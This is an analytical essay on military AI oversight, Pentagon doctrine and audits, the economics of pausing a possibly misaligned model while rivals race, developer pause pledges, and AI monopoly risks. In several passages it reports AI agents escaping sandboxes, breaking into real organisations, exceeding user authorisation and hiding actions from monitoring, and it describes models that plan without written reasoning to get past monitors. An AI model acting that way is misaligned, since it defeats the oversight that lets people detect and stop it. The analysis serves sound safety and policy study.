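A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. But the department's targeting doctrine, which it revised in April without telling the public, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes the doctrine as saying that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".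 The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas.

Whether an officer initiates strikes or only monitors them matters most when the officer is busy or confused. An officer who must start each strike can prevent a bad one by doing nothing, while one who only monitors has to notice the mistake and intervene in time.

### Secrecy and the spread of military AI

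An analyst might notice that a model keeps proposing targets outside the area commanders assigned it. Because the model, the intelligence and the operation are all secret, the analyst could tell a superior, but perhaps not the engineers who trained the model or a hospital that uses a civilian version of it. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared records in July, but companies can't easily do that when some of the records are on classified networks.

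Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to learn why a strike went wrong. The Pentagon is investigating a strike in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base. AI may not have been involved. An investigator would need records of what each source contributed to know whether a bad target came from an old map, a mistaken analyst or a model, and in most wars the public never sees such records.

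Military staff are also using AI more widely. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil service, which gives them access to commercial models, grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official cited in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. Much of this use is office work, and a model that drafts a report for Congress can do little harm on its own. Other plans would give AI more power. Agent Network, one of the priority projects in Hegseth's January memo, is meant to develop agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

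If thousands of offices use the same model, they also share its faults. Using several developers' models makes a shared fault less likely but gives the military more models to examine. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply frontier AI for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation staff and facilities to match.

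Some parts of the Pentagon have tightened their rules. Since September, a person has had to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical or security-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models they used. These records would help investigators trace a fault to a particular model, even if reviewers had missed it.

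### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's AI safeguards on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* lists uses such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. The GAO asked about six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon adopted in 2021, which call for measures such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

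The table shows three of the results. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each, which is the range of shares across all the Pentagon's AI projects that would be reasonably compatible with the result if the GAO had picked its ten projects at random.

| Officials' answers | Number out of 10 | Compatible share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 | 26% to 88% |
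| Requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets | 4 | 12% to 74% |
| Did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 | 7% to 65% |

The ranges are too wide to show whether these problems are common or fairly unusual among the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even these ranges understate the uncertainty, because the sample was apparently not random. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the ten as selected use cases. The auditors also relied on what officials told them, and some projects were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have decided how to monitor the finished system.

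The six teams that identified risks may be safer than a team that never looked for any. Most of the officials reported at least first steps towards following the tenets, which are non-binding guidance. None of the answers shows that any system was misaligned. The three uncertain answers about monitoring are the most relevant to whether people could stop a misaligned system, because such a system may behave well in tests and start to misbehave only after deployment.

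The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete in April. A council where different parts of the department could discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told auditors that more cooperation could have helped with problems they faced during that gap.

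The council had stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth's memo, so rushed deployment does not explain all of this. Officials blamed other work, including writing guidance on generative AI. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Unless the council works well, a team that finds a fault in a model may not know which other teams to warn.

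### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Military commanders have strong reasons to want weapons they can control, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target wastes ammunition and may kill their own soldiers. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations. Soldiers may also refuse to use a system they don't trust, so rushing it into service can leave it unused.

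The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions.

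Under a US Defense Department directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before deployment. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this review as extremely rigorous. It also notes that, contrary to a common belief, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop".

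The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. A spokesperson told the publication in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the review. That may be because nobody had proposed a sufficiently autonomous weapon, but it also means the process had no track record at that point. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. It wants the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent.

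The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, but not from testing, if an operator supervises them. A Patriot battery that protects a base from missiles probably qualifies. More importantly for misaligned AI, the directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons at all. It therefore does not require the three officials to approve a hacking agent like those in the July intrusion, or a language model that only recommends targets, though other rules may cover these systems.

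Frequent updates may also conflict with careful review. If an update changes an autonomous weapon's algorithms so much that the original approval no longer covers it, the directive requires the senior officials to approve the new version both before formal development and before deployment. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days. If the military builds such models into autonomous weapons, either some updates will have to wait or the reviewers will have to treat large changes as small ones. The June presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of Bloomberg's report. That deadline passed in early September, apparently without a public replacement for the 2023 directive.

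### When delay costs lives

Waiting to deploy military software can also kill people. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running continuously for about 100 hours, and a small timing error in its software had grown large enough that the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

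An attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre to its target in 36 seconds, so a defence that waits for several people to agree may be useless. In a memo of 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using an anti-drone system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. Temporary approvals are available only when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

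How much testing is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure could do. Suppose an automatic anti-drone gun would save two soldiers a month, and three more months of testing would lower the chance of a malfunction that kills 20 people from 10% to 5%. On average, the delay would lead to six deaths and prevent one. Now suppose a network of general-purpose agents would also save two soldiers a month, but its failure could kill 10,000 people. With the same reduction in risk, the delay would still lead to six deaths but would prevent 500 on average. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an argument for fielding anti-drone guns quickly may not justify quickly connecting a new language model to many military systems.

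Faster development does not always require less testing. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that auditors recommend the methods of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly as the design changes and keep asking users what goes wrong. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. Testing this way could reveal faults sooner, including some forms of misalignment, as long as testers have the authority to delay a release when they find one.

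### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

An agreement between rivals could reduce the pressure on each to remove people from military decisions. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

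The Chinese account is less specific. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control". This understanding is unwritten, whereas a White House statement recorded an agreement between Xi and President Biden in November 2024. They agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The 2024 agreement is better documented but covers far fewer decisions.

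Bessent's wording would permit a great deal of autonomy. A general could approve an operation in the morning and let AI choose thousands of targets that day, and a human would still have been involved in launching it. It also leaves open what counts as a major operation. Neither country can easily see whether an officer or a program in the other's command centre chose a particular target, so a government that fears falling behind may doubt that its rival is keeping the promise.

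## Deciding to pause or switch off while a rival carries on

People may know that an AI system could be misaligned and still leave it running. The first three links of stopping capacity provide evidence of danger. At the fourth, someone has to judge the danger serious enough to justify what they would lose by stopping. They would lose more if a rival carried on, even though the evidence would be the same.

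### A threshold for stopping

Suppose a developer suspects that its best model has a hidden goal. If it keeps the model running, its expected loss is the chance that the model is misaligned multiplied by the loss if it is. If it stops, it gives up the model's service for certain, and it also gives up an advantage if its rival continues. The developer should therefore stop when

chance of misalignment > (cost of lost service + chance the rival continues × advantage ceded) ÷ loss if the system is misaligned

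Suppose the loss is $1,000 billion, the cost of lost service $10 billion and the advantage $90 billion. If the rival is certain to stop as well, the threshold is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. If the rival is certain to continue, it is (10 + 90) ÷ 1,000, or 10%. A developer that sees the same 5% chance of misalignment in both cases would stop in the first and carry on in the second.

Better monitoring may not change the decision. If the rival is sure to continue, a tool that raises the developer's estimate of the risk from 2% to 8% won't lead it to pause, because 8% is still below the threshold for pausing.

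When the estimate lies between 1% and 10%, the developer's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do. At 5%, it should stop if it thinks the rival is less than about 44% likely to continue. Two developers in this position may both stop or both carry on, because each does what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh's race model has a similar middle range, where either outcome can last.

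### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only the losses that the decision-maker bears. Suppose the developer would suffer 100 of the 1,000 in losses, and the public the rest. If a rival is sure to continue, the developer's threshold is 100 ÷ 100, or 100%, so it would have no reason to stop even if it were certain that the model was misaligned. If the public does not care which company is ahead, it would lose only the model's service when the developer stops, and its threshold would be 1% whatever the rival did. Courts and regulators can narrow this gap by making developers pay for the harm they do to others.

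The rule also assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If the rival's system had a 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe anyway, stopping would prevent only half of the expected loss, and the threshold would double from 10% to 20%. This adjustment applies to disasters that can happen only once, such as human extinction. The harms from smaller accidents add up, so one developer's carelessness does not make another's accident less harmful.

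A temporary pause can make sense even when a permanent stop does not. Suppose a two-week pause would lose the developer 1 unit of value in service and 4 in advantage over its rival, but give it a 50% chance of finding and fixing any misalignment. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of misalignment is above 1%, even if the rival is certain to continue.

Finally, the developer has to estimate the chance that its AI is misaligned, and the people estimating it may want to keep going. An executive who has promised investors a new model by spring has a reason to believe the engineer who thinks an alert is harmless.

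### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer can try to settle the question in advance by promising to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic did so in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set out the precautions required at each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the precautions for the next level in place before its models reached it.

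Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made delay depend on competitors. Its main commitments concern "highly capable" models, then defined roughly as those that could double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and it has yet to match them.

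These commitments do not cover a close race against a careless competitor, which is when the temptation to continue is greatest. They also do not apply when Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, because both require evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgement. The second commitment is especially hard to trigger. If each of four competitors had an independent 80% chance of meeting the safety condition, all four would meet it only 41% of the time.

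Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

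The argument against pausing works if the developer that would pause is more careful than the others and would use its lead to make AI safer. But any developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none will pause. A firm promise to stop can also reassure a worried competitor that it will not fall behind by stopping too, but a promise that lapses once the competitor catches up is much less reassuring.

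People who followed the policy disagreed about how much had changed. An Anthropic insider who had pushed for the new version defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the EA Forum. The insider pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The insider also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause even if its rivals did not. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the old text clearly read as an unconditional promise, so making it conditional was a massive change.

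In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it is free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its scaling policy does not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still says the company cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic may therefore pause in a close race, but outsiders cannot count on it.

OpenAI has a similar clause for safeguards rather than pauses. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which explains its 2025 rules for managing severe risks, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level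 more protective".

The test of overall risk makes more sense for misuse than for accidents. If a competitor already sells a model that helps criminals break into banks, a second such model gives them little extra help. But a second misaligned model can cause an accident of its own. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of causing an accident, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. A competitor's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to relax precautions against misalignment.

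OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then the company had paused some of its work without waiting for its competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer (Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra*. The pause was partial, because smaller training runs and tests continued (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). Even so, OpenAI writes that meeting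 its new security standards involved "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Anthropic also paused some work after its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, it reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again after the escape of 20 September, which a configuration error had made possible. This time it stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

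The pause therefore seems to have produced useful information about real faults. But OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

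OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. A competitor that had stopped training in response to OpenAI's pause and relied on public announcements could have stayed idle for those three weeks. An agreement to pause would have the same verification problem as the channel between the United States and China.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. OpenAI gave up sales, but probably less of an advantage than if it had deleted the model, because a company can shelve a release and still use the model internally.

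A developer that cared only about staying ahead would not have made any of these decisions. They are good evidence that competition does not always prevent a pause, and that developers will sometimes accept a disadvantage that their competitors do not. But these cases were relatively easy, because the companies had proof that their agents had escaped or broken into other organisations' computers, and they would have faced more public anger and legal trouble if they had carried on as before.

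The pauses were also short. Eleven days is about a tenth of the four months between the releases of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's comparable model. A developer might behave differently if it needed a year to fix the problem, or if the only evidence were ambiguous measurements of the internals of a model that had not yet misbehaved.

### Calls to slow down together

Developers could lower one another's thresholds for stopping by agreeing to slow down together. In the earlier example, an agreement that reduced the chance of the rival continuing from 100% to 30% would lower the threshold from 10% to 3.7%. A developer that saw a 5% chance of misalignment would then stop.

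Early in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to using the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, the news agency ANI reported.

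Anthropic could accept evaluators on its own because they would not force it to fall behind. The evaluators might also help developers estimate how dangerous their systems are. But better estimates do not guarantee that a developer will pause while competitors carry on, and Amodei's plan for a pause depends on other people agreeing. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed, suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. The Chinese specialists at the Hong Kong forum also opposed slowing down.

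President Trump rejected the idea. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a few days later promised never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Companies can still slow down voluntarily, as OpenAI did that month. But without the government they have no obvious way to force a competitor to join them, and one refusal may be enough to make the others keep going.

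### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

Stopping an AI system is harder once people depend on it. The Pentagon learned this in 2026, when it tried to stop using Anthropic's model Claude. The dispute was about who could decide how the military used Claude, and nobody claimed that the model was misaligned.

Government agencies and the military had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first developer of advanced AI to supply agencies doing classified work. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded to be able to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either but would not accept the restrictions. It threatened to end a contract worth up to $200 million and to use a Korean War-era law to compel Anthropic to cooperate, according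 to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but announced a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. The formal notice came the following week and was "effective immediately", according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

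Claude was already part of the Maven platform when the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, estimated it would take more than a month just to begin moving the Iran operations away from Anthropic's products (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

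The six months ended in late August with Claude still in use. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic. Former defence officials, contractors and others told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September, for intelligence work and operations against Iran. On 5 October, the Pentagon announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

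Claude therefore stayed in military use for about seven months after the order to remove it, and the Pentagon missed its own deadline by more than five weeks. The start date is certain. The end date comes from the BBC's unnamed sources and the Pentagon's own statement, which are consistent, since the last use the sources described came only a week before the announcement. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* confirms the statement, though its figure of eight months is slightly too long.

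Some use may have continued after that. On 20 November, CNBC asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, whether the department was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he replied "not for sort of war activities" and also ruled out supply chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow. He may have meant that the department wasn't using Claude at all, or only that it wasn't using it for those purposes.

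Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude would have been hard to remove quickly because it was so deeply integrated into Maven. Besides helping to select targets, Claude and other models processed data from satellite images and drone footage and helped analysts prepare one-page reports for their superiors (TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*). A replacement had to do all of this during a war. But the BBC could not establish why the Pentagon missed its deadline. The court cases may have played a part, and a former official described concern about switching to OpenAI's and other tools.

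The seven-month delay is a poor guide to how long an emergency shutdown would take, because the Pentagon had given itself six months and might have moved much faster if officers had believed that Claude was dangerous. The delay is better evidence of how much the Pentagon would lose without the service. If heavy dependence raised that loss from 10 to 150 in the earlier example, the threshold for switching off would be 15% with a rival sure to stop and 24% with one sure to continue. Officers in the middle of a war might then keep using a model that they thought had a 20% chance of being misaligned, if they expected the rival to continue. The Pentagon has cleared more companies since the dispute began, and having several suppliers should reduce the loss, but only if staff can switch models without rebuilding the software around them.

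### Who should be able to restrict a model

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the government had used two laws to label the company a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

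The judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". They held that the relevant issue was the restrictions it builds into Claude, and that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might change the model to block work the contract allowed (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its government model after deployment, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

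The Pentagon's fear is understandable, since no commander wants a supplier to be able to disable a tool during a battle. But a developer's ability to disable its model could also help stop a misaligned one. The developer may learn of a fault from other customers before the military notices anything, and it could restrict the model at once. If only the military can restrict the model, the developer has to persuade officers who depend on it and whose enemy will not stop.

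Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to such a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

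OpenAI's experience suggests that the former officials overstate the danger. Its Pentagon contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon has still adopted OpenAI's tools more widely. Either the details of the restrictions matter a lot, or, as the California judge found, the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. In either case, a developer couldn't have much confidence that it could restrict a model the military uses without losing the customer.

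## What changes when one firm or state controls frontier AI

Concentrated control of frontier AI could make a misaligned system either harder or easier to stop. The Pentagon could give up Claude because other companies had models to replace it. If a single developer made every frontier model, its customers would have to keep using a suspect system or do without frontier AI. But that developer would have no competitor to worry about when it considered switching the system off.

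### Computing power, models and the right to say stop

Running frontier AI requires large numbers of specialised chips and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. To shut it down, someone with the authority to do so must give the order, and staff must carry it out. An organisation has complete control if it holds the chips and the weights and nobody outside can force it to shut the AI down.

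At present, different organisations often hold these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their own weights but rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic also rents some from its competitor SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In an emergency, a cloud company could cut off a tenant's access to chips, and a government could order both the cloud company and the tenant to shut down, even if it owned no chips itself. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy.

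The table shows how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI measures it as the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would provide the same power.

| Developer | Estimate (millions of H100s) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
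| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

No developer was close to a monopoly. OpenAI had about 28% of these five developers' combined computing power, and Google DeepMind may have had more. All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media.

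However, the leaders' share could grow quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. This is only an illustration, because chip factories may not be able to keep up.

Ownership of the chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. About 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, compared with about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. American courts and police have authority over data centres in the United States, whoever rents them, so the US government is closer than any company to being able to stop most of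 the world's frontier AI.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea, though many of these were not at the frontier. A few companies, mostly in one country, therefore control frontier AI, but no single organisation has complete control.

### Why a monopoly might miss a dangerous system

A developer's tests and monitoring tools tend to reflect the assumptions of the people who built its models. If those people believe that a model always writes down its plans, they will build monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that can plan without writing anything down will get past all of these monitors. Another developer might find the problem with a different method, but if there is no other developer, the mistake may go unnoticed until the model does something people can see.

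A monopoly also has more power over its own staff. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. If OpenAI had been the only frontier developer, he would have had to choose between keeping quiet and leaving the field. Most engineers are less well known and have less to fall back on. A government project could also classify its work, so that an engineer who warned outsiders would risk prison.

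Competitors have reasons to look for each other's faults. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought write in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project would leave fewer organisations with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Competition can also lead developers to publish safety research in order to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Customers will notice if a model keeps getting their accounts wrong, but they can't easily notice a hidden goal, so this last incentive is weaker for misalignment than for ordinary faults.

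If everyone relies on one developer's model, a single fault can affect every bank and hospital at once. Switching the model off would also cause more disruption, so people would tolerate more danger before doing it. A monopoly would also weaken everyone else's defenses. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents largely with its own AI, but a monopoly has no competitive reason to sell its best systems, so others may have much weaker tools than the system they are trying to stop.

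It also matters whether the monopoly is a company or a state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what might happen if the first project to build AGI quickly became far more capable than everyone else. A company would be less likely than a government to escape outside control, because its government could watch it and take it over by force. A government that ran the project would have no such authority above it. Other countries might still be able to threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts, but these are slow and dangerous ways to get a faulty system switched off.

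### The control rods at Chernobyl

The Soviet state designed, built, ran and inspected its own nuclear reactors. In the type used at Chernobyl, operators could slow or stop the reaction by lowering control rods into the core. The rods absorbed neutrons, which keep the reaction going, but most had a length of graphite attached below them. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there briefly strengthened. Under some conditions, an emergency shutdown could therefore increase the reactor's power.

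Engineers discovered this in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania. The Chernobyl plant's web page *Reasons and scale of the accident* reports that tests that December also showed the effect in Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded.

The chief designer told the other plants about the problem and said he would change the design. He also said there would be limits on how far operators could raise the rods. But the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reports that he never changed the design, nobody imposed the limits, and the plants did not add his recommended precautions to their operating instructions. Many people in the industry apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. Those conditions arose on 26 April 1986, when the crew ran a test with almost all the rods raised.

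The state did not keep the defect entirely secret from the plants, but the warning did little to help the operators. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, nobody had told them that the design was dangerous, and they did not know that the test could make the reactor explode. Staff at Chernobyl also did not know what had caused a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad.

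The Soviet nuclear industry largely supervised itself. The ministry responsible for the design of Chernobyl's reactor also contained the committee that supervised nuclear safety, until the government separated them in 1984. Designers had to list every way a new plant broke the safety rules, but Chernobyl's safety report listed none, and the committee approved it in 1975. A Soviet commission later found several serious violations. Because the plant officially had none, nobody had worked out how to compensate for them. The IAEA's advisers concluded that an independent review would surely have revealed the defects.

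After the explosion, Soviet officials blamed the operators. Valery Legasov, a senior nuclear scientist, told reporters that the designer was guilty only of failing to foresee their "awkward and silly acts" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The Soviet account given to foreign experts that August left out the defect in the rods. Some Western analysts found that this account could not easily explain how fast the power had risen, and they suggested the rods as a cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. People outside the Soviet system helped expose the fault, but only after the accident.

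The defect was not especially hard to fix. The Soviet Union reported that it had since installed better rods and cut the time to insert them fully from 18 seconds to 12. The operators were also partly to blame, because they changed the test plan on the spot when they could not reach the intended power.

Having several companies does not guarantee that a warning reaches the people who need it. In 1977, the United States had competing reactor manufacturers and a separate safety regulator. That year, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so by March 1979, when operators made the same mistake at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and the reactor partly melted.

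The Soviet case is therefore a stronger argument for independent inspection than for having many developers. A second reactor designer would not have helped the crew at Chernobyl unless someone had the power to examine the first designer's work and shut down an unsafe plant. Similarly, an AI monopoly with a strong outside inspector might be safer than five AI companies that nobody inspects.

### Why a single project might be easier to stop

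With only one project, companies would no longer race against each other. Such races tend to shift resources from safety to speed when the same total is split among more firms. There would also be fewer systems to watch. A government with 100 qualified inspectors could assign all of them to one project, but only 20 to each of five. It might not be able to hire enough inspectors to make up the difference, because few people understand frontier models and developers pay them well.

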